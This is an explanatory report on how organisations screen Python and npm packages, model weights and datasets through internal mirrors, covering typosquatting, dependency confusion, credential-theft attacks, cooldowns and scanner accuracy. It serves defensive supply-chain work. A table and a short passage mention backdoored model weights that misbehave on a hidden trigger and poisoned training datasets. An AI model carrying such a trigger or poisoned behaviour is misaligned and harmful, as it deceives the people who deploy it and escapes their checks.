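# Screening machine-learning packages, model weights and datasets with internal dependency mirrors

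## What is an internal dependency mirror, and what is it meant to stop?

An internal dependency mirror is an organisation's own copy of, or gateway to, the public sites where programmers download ready-made code. Staff and build machines (the computers that assemble finished software) install from the mirror instead of the public site, so the organisation can decide in one place what comes in. Public sites for code packages are called registries, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript. Machine-learning teams also download trained models and datasets from model hubs such as Hugging Face. An artifact is any package, model, dataset or other item taken in from outside.

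Registries let almost anyone publish. PyPI requires only an account and a verified email address, according to *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025), a survey of how Python packages depend on one another. Too much is also published for anyone to read it all. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, about 360 a day, and its *Incident Report* (2026) puts the rate at 700 to 800 a day the following spring.

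### One command, many packages

Suppose a developer wants to run a language model and types `pip install transformers`. Pip is Python's standard installer, and transformers is a widely used library for loading and running models. Pip fetches PyPI's list of the files available under that name, discards those that do not fit the machine's operating system or Python version, and picks the best match among the rest, normally the newest release. Then it reads which other packages that release needs and repeats the search for each of them and for their dependencies. Most of the files are wheels, the ready-built format for Python packages, which pip only has to unpack. Some packages come as source code with a setup script, which pip runs during installation with the developer's permissions.

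JFrog, which sells the widely used mirror product Artifactory, gives a worked example in *How to download the models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories*. After the one command, the list of installed packages has 16 names besides transformers and pip. The developer chose only transformers. Some of the 16 are direct dependencies, which transformers itself requires, and the rest are indirect dependencies, which another dependency requires.

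The number of dependencies a package usually brings in depends on how one counts them. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) found an average of 4.2 direct and 6.1 indirect dependencies for 50 popular PyPI packages. For npm the averages were 30.9 and 52.8, though these include tools that only a package's own developers need. Mahon and colleagues found averages of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies across 378,573 PyPI packages. Their indirect figure is so large because they counted a package again for each additional path that led to it. Arafat's figures are the better guide to how many packages get installed, while the larger figure gives a sense of how many routes a bad package has into an installation.

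Often no person types the install command. PyPI (2026) reported about thirteen billion requests a day, including downloads, and attributed part of the year's growth to automated builds and AI agents that install packages for people.

### Three kinds of mirror

To use a mirror, the organisation changes one pip setting, the address of the index. Developers run the same command as before, but pip now sends the request to the organisation's own server. How that server gets its files determines what it can check.

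A full copy holds everything in the registry. The usual tool for PyPI is bandersnatch, a free program that downloads the whole index and afterwards fetches only what has changed. A complete copy took 38 GB in December 2012, according to *setting up a "full" mirror* (Stufft, 2012). By August 2026 PyPI listed its total at 43.6 TB, more than a thousand times as much. A full copy suits a network with no internet connection, and the organisation can scan every file before anyone requests it. However, bandersnatch does not scan for malware as it copies. Its optional filters select packages by name, version, platform, size and similar metadata, so malware under an unremarkable name can pass through them.

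A pull-through cache starts out empty. According to Google Cloud, the cache in its Artifact Registry product downloads a version of a package from the public source when someone first requests it, then stores that copy and serves it for later requests. For Python, the cache also fetches a new list of available versions once the old one is more than an hour old. A cache needs far less storage than a full copy. Velodex's *From bandersnatch*, written by the developers of a newer caching tool, estimates that most mirrors serve a set of packages thousands of times smaller than PyPI. But a cache alone provides very little defence. It fetches a new release only when somebody is already waiting for the file, and unless the organisation has added a check at that point, it passes on whatever PyPI has.

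A curated repository contains only what someone has approved. Posit's *Curated PyPI Sources* documents a version in which an administrator uploads a list of package names, with optional version limits, and picks a date. The repository then offers only those packages, as PyPI had them on that date. A reviewer can look at every file before any user sees it, but the software only enforces the list and does not examine the code. If an entry names a package without a version, the repository includes every release up to the chosen date, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. The list also has to cover indirect dependencies, or installs fail, and users do not get security fixes until someone moves the date forward. Large organisations tend to accept these drawbacks. According to the textbook chapter *Package Management in the Enterprise*, most enterprises block software that they have not explicitly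 allowed.

Commercial products let an organisation mix these arrangements. According to JFrog's *Repository Management*, Artifactory has local repositories for in-house packages, remote repositories that cache public ones, and virtual repositories that combine several repositories behind one address. Sonatype's Nexus has similar types called hosted, proxy and group, and Google's Artifact Registry is organised the same way. Devpi is a free caching server for PyPI. With any of these tools, an organisation can also set admission rules, the conditions an artifact must meet before the mirror serves it.

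### What the mirror is up against

The simplest attack is typosquatting, in which someone uploads a malicious package whose name is a likely mistyping of a popular package's name. PyPI's security staff wrote in their 2026 incident report that most malware on the site still arrives in newly created packages, many of them typosquats. A curated repository stops nearly all typosquats without scanning because the misspelt names are not on its list of approved packages. A full copy of PyPI or a plain cache will deliver them just as PyPI would.

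Dependency confusion works even when the user types the package name correctly. Many companies have private packages with names that exist only on their own server. If pip is set up to search both that server and PyPI, it pools the results and takes the best match. An attacker who guesses a private name can therefore publish a package on PyPI with the same name and a higher version number, and pip will install the attacker's version. Gebauer (2017) described this in *The sad and insecure state of commercial private package indexes*, a post to a Python mailing list, after finding that two hosting companies were telling customers to set pip up to search both. One company replied, in effect, that its product was supposed to work this way.

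Four years later, the security researcher Alex Birsan used the method, with harmless code, to get inside the networks of Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, and collected over $130,000 in rewards, as Willison (2021) recounted in *10th February 2021*. The attack reached machine learning in December 2022. The PyTorch project, which makes one of the main deep-learning libraries, kept a package called torchtriton on its own server but had not claimed the name on PyPI, where somebody else registered it. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux with pip got the impostor, which contained a program for uploading SSH keys and other private files.

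The weakness is that pip treats separate servers as one pool of names. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, proposed that registries publish data showing when two servers carry the same project, so that installers would no longer have to guess. Python's packaging community accepted the idea provisionally but rejected it three years later because nobody had met the conditions for adopting it. Protection still depends on configuration, and a mirror helps most directly here by giving pip a single address, behind which a virtual repository searches the private packages first. JetBrains' *Proxy Remote Package Repositories* describes a different approach in the company's Space platform, where, by default, a mirror that had taken a package from one source accepted updates to it only from that source.

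A list of approved names and a fixed search order offer little protection when a genuine package's publishing account is compromised. In March 2026 attackers obtained a publishing credential for LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to call many companies' language models, and uploaded releases that stole passwords and keys. PyPI took 2 hours and 32 minutes to block them, and in that time users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetch the newest version. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). It had received the package as an indirect dependency of a code editor plugin.

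Attackers can also use stolen credentials to compromise more packages. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 searched each infected machine for credentials, used them to log in to npm as the developer, and published infected versions of that developer's packages. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Neither attack would have affected a curated repository fixed at an earlier date, but a plain cache would have fetched the compromised release the first time someone requested it.

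Known vulnerabilities are a far more common problem. They are accidental flaws, listed in public databases, that attackers can exploit in software already in use. Mahon and colleagues checked Python packages against just 67 such flaws. They found 4,655 packages that cannot be installed without a vulnerable version of some dependency, and another 141,044, more than a third of the sample, that allow one. However, matching version numbers this way overstates the danger. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examined 3,831 packages that require a vulnerable version of a dependency and found only 312 whose own code could reach the flaw. A mirror that blocked those versions would break about eleven packages that cannot reach the flaw for each one that can.

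One of the older reasons for keeping a mirror is to protect against releases becoming unavailable. If a publisher deletes an old version or the registry goes down, a program that depends on it can stop building. In the mailing-list discussion *The sad and insecure state of commercial private package indexes*, Coghlan (2017) called lists of approved packages, combined with caches the organisation controls, the typical answer to Gebauer's worry. He gave repeatable builds as a benefit alongside security, since the organisation can rebuild its software even if the publisher deletes every earlier release.

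Speed and cost were the other old reasons for running a mirror, and they still apply. OpenDev, which runs test machines for open-source projects, once kept a full mirror of PyPI and now runs a caching proxy to reduce its requests over the internet, as one of its operators wrote in a discussion of *PEP 833*. PyPI now lists caching first among the ways its users can help.

A cache that keeps deleted releases so that later builds still work will also keep malware after the registry has removed it. This is why, after Shai-Hulud, CISA told organisations to search their own artifact repositories for infected packages.

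### Libraries, weights and datasets

Machine-learning projects download models and datasets as well as packages. The developer who installed transformers still needs a model, and usually downloads one from Hugging Face as a set of weights (the numbers produced by training) and some settings files. Training the model further also requires a dataset. These downloads do not go through pip, so redirecting pip does not redirect them. Artifactory can also cache files from Hugging Face, and JFrog documents a separate setting that sends requests for models and datasets to Artifactory.

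| | Library | Weights | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | Kilobytes to about a gigabyte per wheel | Hundreds of megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | Kilobytes to many terabytes |
| Who publishes it | The project's maintainers, on a registry | Companies, universities and individuals, on a model hub; many are altered copies of someone else's model | Companies, universities and individuals, on a model hub or their own sites |
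| Can it run code? | Yes, at installation or whenever a program uses it | In some formats, notably pickle, Python's own format for saved objects | Not as plain text or tables; yes if it comes with a loading script or as a pickle file |
| Harm without running code | Very little | The model may misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in its input | Planted examples can change how a model trained on it behaves (data poisoning) |

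Ordinary package screening cannot handle the case in the bottom row. Malware scanners and vulnerability databases deal with code, so they find nothing in a file of weights that holds only numbers, even if someone has trained the model to misbehave.

Size also limits how much an organisation can copy and inspect. Posit's *PyPI Mirror* recommends starting with 50 GB of storage for a team that does no deep learning, and 500 GB or more for one that does, just to hold the libraries. JFrog says a single language model can be 70 GB after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). Eight models of that size would take up 560 GB, which is more than 500 GB even without any packages.

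## How does a mirror decide which packages to let in?

An installer such as pip contacts the mirror at least twice for each new package, once for a list of the available files and again for the file it chooses. The mirror can apply its admission rules at either point. Where it applies them affects what the developer sees and how easily someone can get around the rules.

### From request to download

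When a developer runs `pip install transformers` with pip pointed at the organisation's mirror, pip and the mirror communicate in a standard format defined in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*.

1. Pip requests the list of files for transformers. Each entry gives a file name and a link, and usually a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. An entry can also include the upload time and a link to a record of how the file was published.
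2. The mirror gets the list from PyPI or from its own storage, removes the files that break its rules, and changes the remaining links to point to itself.
3. Pip's resolver, the part that works out which versions are compatible, chooses from the files that remain. Pip then requests a list for each dependency in turn.
4. Pip requests the chosen files. If the mirror has a stored copy, it sends that. Otherwise it downloads the file from PyPI, runs any checks that need the contents, and then either stores and sends the file or returns an error.

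The change to the links in step 2 is easy to overlook, but without it pip would read the filtered list and then download the files directly from PyPI, because the standard allows links to any server. The mirror could then neither check the files nor keep a copy.

Removing a version from the list hides it without blocking it. If a mirror refuses releases less than ten days old and version 4.2 of a library came out yesterday, pip receives a list that ends at the month-old version 4.1 and installs that version without an error. But many projects keep a lockfile, a record of the exact versions they use, and some lockfiles include the address of each file. An installer working from one of these can request 4.2 directly, without using the filtered list. The mirror therefore has to apply its rules again when a file is downloaded from it, and the organisation needs a network block to stop downloads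 from addresses on PyPI.

If a mirror blocks only the download, pip still finds 4.2 on the list, chooses it as the newest version, gets an error and stops, even though 4.1 would have worked. Some mirrors therefore filter the list as well as blocking the download. Cloudsmith, which sells a hosted package repository, removes a quarantined version from the list, so a developer who wants the latest version gets an older one that passes. If the developer requests the quarantined version by number, Cloudsmith returns error 403 ("forbidden") with an explanation that the customer can write. pkggate's *Open-source package firewall proxy for npm and PyPI registries* describes a free tool that also has two gates, the first at the file list.

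### What each rule needs to know

The simplest rules need only a package's name and version. With an allowlist, the mirror serves only the packages on the list. A denylist blocks only packages that somebody has already identified as bad. Other rules depend on information that the registry may not supply.

A mirror can hold back files until they reach a minimum age, in the hope that other people will find any malware in the meantime. To do this it needs the upload time, which registries may leave out of their lists. One release can have several files uploaded at different times, so a well-designed rule checks the age of each file. SecurityBrief reports that Google advises waiting at least 24 hours for npm packages, Cloudsmith suggests three to seven days, and Thinkst's *Introducing Package Proxy* describes a tool that waits ten days. Some installers now offer the same setting, and Willison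 lists seven, including pip and npm, that added or extended it between September 2025 and February 2026. A rule on the mirror also covers developers whose installer is too old to have the setting.

A waiting period also delays security fixes. The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework, a set of practices that Microsoft developed, advises organisations to aim to patch vulnerable packages in under 72 hours, according to Cloudsmith. A ten-day wait without exceptions would hold back a new fix for 240 hours.

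A vulnerability rule needs a database that matches known flaws to package versions, and usually a score for each flaw. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10, while EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. It also helps to know whether a fixed version exists, as one usually does. White and Wheeler (2022), in *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F*, cite a finding by the software company Sonatype that 95.5% of downloads with known vulnerabilities had a safe alternative.

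Cloudsmith argues against blocking a package whose vulnerability has no fix, because the block delays the team without reducing risk. That is reasonable for a package already in use, but less so for one that a team is about to adopt. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of node-serialize, an abandoned npm package whose newest version has a critical flaw. That version is 11 years old, so it would pass any minimum release age. The recommended remedy is not to use the package, but people still download it every week.

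A licence rule checks the licence the publisher declared. Many companies restrict copyleft licences such as the GPL, which can oblige a company to release its own source code if it distributes software that includes a package under that licence. Such a package may arrive as an indirect dependency that nobody chose, and the problem is much harder to fix if the company finds it only during an audit or a sale.

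A mirror can refuse a release that was published differently from earlier ones. Many projects publish through an automated build service, and some registries record this. If the next release comes directly from somebody's account, an attacker may have stolen a maintainer's credentials. The *Advisory on Securing the Software Supply Chain and Development Workflows*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), describes how attackers took over the npm account of a main developer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, in March 2026 and published malicious versions. According to Thinkst, the upload method changed in that attack, so a mirror with this rule would have refused the releases however old they became. The rule cannot help with a project that has always uploaded by hand.

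A malware verdict comes from a scanner or from a shared list of packages that researchers have confirmed as malicious. Cloudsmith considers these lists reliable enough to justify blocking every match everywhere. However, a new malicious package will not be on any list yet. pkggate has sample rules that need no verdict, such as refusing packages that run scripts during installation or have no link to their source code. Many harmless packages also have these traits, so these rules produce more false alarms.

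Rules can conflict, and products resolve conflicts differently. DevGuard's *Dependency Proxy with Malicious Package Firewall* documents a proxy in which the last matching rule applies. If an administrator adds an exception for a package after the malware block, the proxy will serve that package even when it is on the malware list, so the malware block has to come last. Cloudsmith tells customers of its product to put the malware block first. It also advises running new rules without enforcement for a while, since a rule that looks narrow can match far more packages than expected.

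### Package Proxy

In June 2026, the security company Thinkst released Package Proxy, a small open-source program that runs on servers at Cloudflare, a hosting company. It handles requests from npm, the Python installers pip and uv, and the Rust installer cargo. Thinkst deployed it by changing the settings on its developers' laptops, without installing new software on them.

Package Proxy checks a package when an installer requests information about it. If the package passes, Package Proxy fetches it and sends it on. If not, it returns a 404 error, as a registry does for a package that does not exist. This works with every installer, but the error doesn't show the developer that a rule blocked the package. Cloudsmith's 403 message can include the reason for the block and instructions for appealing. If pip's settings list a second index, pip will look there as well, so Package Proxy has to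 be the only index listed.

Thinkst listed seven checks it would ideally make and built those quick enough to run while a developer waits. Each release must be at least ten days old. On PyPI and npm, where the upload method is sometimes visible, a release must not have been uploaded by a less secure method than the ones before it. The organisation can also keep an allowlist and a denylist. Thinkst left out code scanning because it would take minutes to hours. It also left out a check for maintainers whose email domains have expired, partly because PyPI packages need not list an email address. An attacker could buy an expired domain and use it to take over the maintainer's account.

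For an urgent fix, an administrator can add the exact version to the allowlist. By default, `npm audit`, a command that finds vulnerable packages and can update them, also has access to releases less than ten days old. This exception lets fixes for npm packages arrive quickly, but it partly weakens the age rule, because an update made this way could install a compromised release that is newer than the fix.

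Thinkst credits the age rule with keeping out malicious releases of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and both the age and upload checks with stopping a compromised Bitwarden package. These are the company's own reports, and they don't say whether its developers would otherwise have installed those releases. Thinkst accepts that an attacker could still design a package to pass every check. Its own staff use a stricter version that blocks every npm package until someone approves it.

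### Human approval

Inedo's *How to Vet and Approve PyPI Packages*, a guide from the maker of the ProGet package server, describes a typical approval process with three repositories. The first connects to PyPI and holds packages that nobody has reviewed. When a developer asks for one, a trained approver examines its licence, known vulnerabilities and general quality, and moves it to a second repository for approved packages. The third repository combines the approved packages with the company's own, and is the only one that developers and build machines use. If someone adds an unapproved package to a project, the build fails.

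Reviewing every update takes a lot of time, so Inedo suggests approving some packages in advance. One example is constructs, a package from Amazon's cloud business that gets up to ten updates a week, because Inedo thinks Amazon's releases are likely to be good. The requests library, which fetches web pages, changes only once or twice a year, so an approver can review each new version. An attacker could still steal a trusted publisher's credentials, as happened with LiteLLM. A minimum release age for packages approved in advance would reduce that risk without giving approvers more work.

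Veracode's *Internally Hosted Dependencies* questions whether manual review can keep up when an organisation has tens or hundreds of thousands of dependencies, each changing independently. Under Cloudsmith's approach, packages that pass the automatic rules need no approval, and people review only the exceptions. A developer whose package is blocked proposes adding it to the allowlist through the existing code review system, and the security team accepts or rejects the change. The system records who made each decision and why.

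### When a public package takes a private name

Most of these rules assume that the mirror knows which package the developer wants. Dependency confusion breaks that assumption.

In Cloudsmith's example, a company has an internal package called acme-utils at version 1.2.0, and an outsider publishes acme-utils 9.9.0 on a public registry. An installer that searches both places picks 9.9.0 unless the project specifies a particular version.

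A mirror does not necessarily prevent this. Even if pip has only one address, a mirror that merges the private and public lists before replying will offer both 1.2.0 and 9.9.0, and pip will again pick 9.9.0. Veracode argues that hosting packages internally can create the problem, since a company with no private packages has no private names for an attacker to copy. This is a reason not to merge the lists carelessly, and a mirror can avoid the problem by tracking which source owns each name.

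Attackers can learn the names of a company's internal packages from its public code, which may still refer to them. Birsan's 2021 demonstration, which made the attack widely known, worked on 35 companies, including Netflix, Tesla and Uber, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). It affected installers for JavaScript, Ruby and Python. *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, from Packagist, the company behind the main PHP registry, traces the problem to companies referring to internal packages by name alone.

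The `--index-url` setting gives pip a single address in place of PyPI, while `--extra-index-url` adds an address and leaves PyPI in place. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* notes that organisations had to correct such settings separately for each code repository or build. Any build machine whose setting has not been corrected remains exposed.

The mirror also needs a rule for which source takes priority. In Cloudsmith, an administrator can mark the public registry as untrusted, and the mirror then ignores newer public versions of any package it holds locally. Its list for acme-utils contains only version 1.2.0, even if someone publishes a newer one publicly. This works only while a local version exists. If somebody deletes the internal package, or a developer requests it before its first upload, the mirror may look for it in the public registry.

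Inedo recommends starting the names of all internal packages with the company's name and blocking every public package whose name starts the same way. The block also covers names the company has not used yet. Older internal packages with names that don't start this way each need their own entry on the denylist for public sources or a placeholder on the public registry.

Veracode mainly advises stating the exact version a project needs. If a project requires acme-utils 1.2.0, pip will not install 9.9.0. But an outsider can also publish a 1.2.0, since the version number does not identify the source. Recording the file's hash as well solves this, because pip will reject a file with different contents.

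### The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework

The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) sets an order for adopting these measures. Microsoft has used it internally since 2019 and gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF adopted it in November 2022. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* lists 25 requirements at four levels, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels before it.

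| Level | Purpose | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic control of open-source software | Use package managers; keep local copies and an inventory; scan for known vulnerabilities and licences; update vulnerable packages by hand |
| 2 | Faster repair of known flaws | Automate updates; find unsupported packages; show vulnerabilities during code review; plan for incidents; verify files; configure package sources securely; check that developers use the approved route |
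| 3 | Keeping out malicious packages | Keep a denylist; scan for malware; review code for security; copy source code; verify where packages came from; require a curated repository |
| 4 | Defence against the most capable attackers | Rebuild packages on trusted machines and sign them; produce and sign lists of their components; check the component lists that suppliers provide; write fixes in-house when necessary |

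Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* requires local copies of packages at Level 1 in case a public source becomes unavailable, and a plain pull-through cache is enough to provide them. Level 2 includes secure configuration of package sources, the main defence against dependency confusion. Most of the framework's requirements for a screening mirror come at Level 3, so an organisation could meet every Level 2 requirement and still install a compromised release on the day it appears. None of the framework's 25 requirements sets a minimum release age.

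Microsoft recommends aiming for Level 3 and describes Level 4 as an aspiration. White and Wheeler would often reserve Level 4 for the dependencies of an organisation's most critical projects, because rebuilding packages is hard at scale. They quote a Microsoft executive on the framework's "massive success" but give no figures for attacks it prevented. OpenSSF's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) Project* addresses organisations that develop software with open-source dependencies, and its examples are package registries such as PyPI and npm. The framework gives little direct help with model weights or datasets.

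### Government guidance

*Software Security in Supply Chains*, by the US standards agency NIST, also treats a screening mirror as a later step. Under its basic tier, federal agencies should identify known vulnerabilities and get components from trustworthy repositories. The second tier adds a repository of vetted components, and the third adds automatic collection and scanning of components in a secured internal repository before developers can use them. NIST last updated the page in November 2024.

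Agencies have issued more advice since the attacks of 2025 and 2026. ENISA recommends checking the security of third-party packages about as closely as a company checks its own code. Its example is a ten-line web server built with the npm package express, whose installation brings in 68 packages. Few teams could review all 68 as closely as their own ten lines, so it makes sense to review them once, at the mirror, for everyone. In June 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review their dependencies (ITPro, *NCSC urges organizations to shore up supply chain security practices*).

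In a guide published on July 30, 2026, CISA told US federal agencies to evaluate whether an open-source project is trustworthy before approving a component, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. The guide treats AI separately because a company can release a model under an open-source licence without revealing its training data. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), an agency that cannot see the data and the training process should treat the model as proprietary software of incomplete provenance and apply stricter controls. This means that a mirror should not admit model weights solely because they have an open licence.

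The most detailed official advice on AI components comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which revised its guidance in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends testing outside datasets on isolated systems before they reach internal repositories. For models, it recommends keeping a registry of specific versions that the organisation has tested and approved, and testing each new version. It also recommends file formats that hold only weights and cannot run code.

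The guidance also warns that a hash or signature shows only that a file matches what its publisher released, and someone may have tampered with the data before publication. It suggests model scanners as a further check, but says their effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and tells organisations to assess the tools before relying on them.

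## Do waiting periods and malware scans stop bad packages?

A minimum release age, which many tools call a cooldown, works only if somebody finds a malicious release and gets it removed before the wait ends. In most attacks on popular packages that researchers have timed, this took hours.

### How long malicious releases stay online

Waiting periods began as a protection against broken builds. Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates, added a waiting-period setting in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). The security argument for them became popular in November 2025, when William Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, examined ten attacks. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *package managers need to cool down* that eight of them had attack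 windows of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the ten.

Malicious releases stayed online for less time in a larger tally. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The median release of the 41 stayed online for 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 releases and a seven-day wait 40. A three-day wait would have done as well as a seven-day one, because all 40 releases with known removal times were gone within three days. The removal time of the other release is unknown, so a fourteen-day wait could have stopped at most one more.

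One attack often produces several releases, so the 41 releases are not independent tests. A one-day wait would have fully blocked ten of the twelve attacks. Two of the ten attacks in Woodruff's data lasted a week or more, which is a reason not to settle on three days from Santos-Grueiro's data alone.

These results assume a waiting period without exceptions. Since version 11, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has by default waited one day before accepting a release, but it accepts a younger one if nothing older fits the request, so a project that asks for exactly the compromised version would still get it. Nesbitt lists other default waits of two hours for automatic extension updates in the code editor VS Code, three days for the update tool Dependabot and 21 days for automatic upgrades proposed by the security company Snyk.

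Both tallies mainly describe attacks on established packages, such as those on LiteLLM in March 2026 and Microsoft's Agent Framework in November (Markovic, 2026, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*). Many people install these packages within minutes of a release, and some notice when something is wrong. An obscure package can escape attention for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious PyPI packages, cites one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and had 37,100 downloads. It was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, so no practical waiting period would have kept it out. The tallies also omit attacks that nobody has found yet, so waiting periods must block a smaller share of attacks than the tallies suggest, though how much smaller is unknown.

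PyPI's response times have the same limitation, because they are measured from when somebody reports a package. PyPI says that in 2025 it handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24, and that the slowest took four days. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) shows that most responses two years earlier took up to about eight hours. For LiteLLM, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, about half of the total exposure time.

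### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others getting hacked first. He calls those who don't wait "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and argues that waiting cannot become the standard for everyone because it depends on them.

In carlana's forum thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, the person who wrote the original post on cooldowns argued that those who wait depend mainly on security companies, which scan new releases and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He said scanning companies found the LiteLLM malware, and that although there were victims, the discovery did not depend on their losses.

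LiteLLM is a weak example for this argument, because the first report came from a company that had installed the malware, and PyPI got 13 reports from concerned users. A related attack on telnyx, another PyPI package, is a better example, because reports from PyPI's pool of trusted reporters triggered an automatic block 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. If everyone waited, scanners could still examine each release on its first day, but reports from users would arrive later or not at all. A seven-day wait leaves room for somewhat slower removal, since the median removal time in Santos-Grueiro's data could grow fiftyfold and still be under a week.

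Paterson would prefer registries to hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine it in that time, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would recognise a release they had not made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. The cooldown post also describes a delay at the registry as better in principle, but expresses doubt that registries have the staff to decide which urgent fixes may skip the queue. According to Nesbitt, gem.coop, a small Ruby package server, offers an optional 48-hour delay.

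An internal mirror can act as such a queue for one organisation. Paterson also complains that a developer can bypass a project's waiting period by running `pip install` outside the project. If the mirror enforces the waiting period, it applies to that command too.

### Malware that outlasts the wait

Vishal Agarwal, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, warns that patient attackers will delay their malware's execution to survive any waiting period. Delaying execution does not hide the code, which scanners can read from the day of publication, so the wait still helps if a scanner can recognise the malware from its code alone. It helps much less if people notice an attack only after it has done damage.

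Another way around an age rule would be to add a malicious file to an old release. In 2026 PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, and said it knew of no case of anyone using this method. An age rule's protection also depends on which date is used to calculate age. Nesbitt points out that for GitHub Actions, the scripts that many projects use for automated builds, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code change. A version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday would therefore pass a seven-day wait.

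Santos-Grueiro also tested combining a waiting period with a check on how each release was published. pnpm's version of this check refuses a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. It flagged all five releases that a one-day wait would have missed, so the two rules together would have kept out all 41. However, Santos-Grueiro had to infer that those five lacked evidence of their origin.

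On its own, the check missed 24 of the 41 releases, a false-negative rate of 59%, because those packages had no earlier evidence to compare against. The attackers could also have got 15 of the other 17 past the check by adding their own evidence. The check also doesn't help when an attacker controls the project's normal publishing process. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published this way.

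The check also prevented 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages from installing at their latest version. Fourteen of those failures came from one release of the semver package, a security fix that a maintainer published by hand in 2023. When Santos-Grueiro applied the check only to releases less than a year old, all 16 packages installed.

### Late security fixes

The most serious drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late. A week's delay after a vulnerability is published is more dangerous than an average week before, because attackers can learn from the publication where the flaw is. The delay can therefore matter even though it is short compared with the time that flaws go unnoticed. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and the publication of the vulnerability. In *dependency cooldown considered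 harmful*, Savio uses a simulation to weigh delayed fixes against avoided compromises and concludes against waiting. The result depends on the assumed rates of flaws and attacks, and on how long people take to detect an attack.

AI has increased the number of flaws that need fixing. Published vulnerabilities in Python and pip tripled in a year, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026). At a conference session described in the Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026), maintainers said handling vulnerability reports used to take about 20% of their time on a project and now took "almost all" of it. Many of the reports were written with language models and were duplicates or very poor, but the number of valid ones had also risen.

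The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that this rush can itself cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. A mirror that holds every release for a week gives people time to notice a faulty fix, but it also leaves known flaws open during that week.

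Most tools exempt urgent fixes from the wait, and Dependabot and Renovate do so by default. Dependabot also makes pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript installer, ignore their own waiting periods when it proposes a fix. This doesn't change a mirror's rules, so the mirror needs its own exemption or it could block the version Dependabot proposes. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, is a useful model. It lifts the wait for a package when the version a project already uses has a published vulnerability or has been withdrawn by its publisher.

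An exemption should cover one exact version. In Santos-Grueiro's example, pnpm's origin check blocks Axios 0.30.3 because of how its maintainers published it. A team that responded by exempting the whole package would also have admitted 0.30.4, which an attacker published. A commenter in carlana's thread warns that an attacker could also spread false news of a vulnerability to persuade people to install a malicious "fix" immediately. A mirror can reduce this risk by exempting only versions that an independent vulnerability database lists as fixes, and still scanning them for malware.

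### How accurate are package scanners?

A malware scanner has to find a few bad packages among thousands of harmless ones, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms. Nearly half of its alarms were wrong, but someone could check each day's alarms in a few minutes.

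The researchers also ran the detector for 37 days on 1,596 packages that a large software company used. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, which makes a detector more sensitive, and it raised 1.24 false alarms a day. At the same false-positive rate on all of PyPI's new packages, reviewers would face about 250 false alarms a day. An organisation's mirror handles far fewer packages than PyPI, so its staff can use a scanner that would raise too many false alarms for PyPI's staff to review.

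PyPI's earlier malware scanning produced too many false positives. Researchers at the security company Chainguard found that it caught most malware but mistakenly flagged as many as a third of packages, according to Dark Reading. Zack Newman, one of the researchers, said that for PyPI's volunteers "the return on effort just isn't there".

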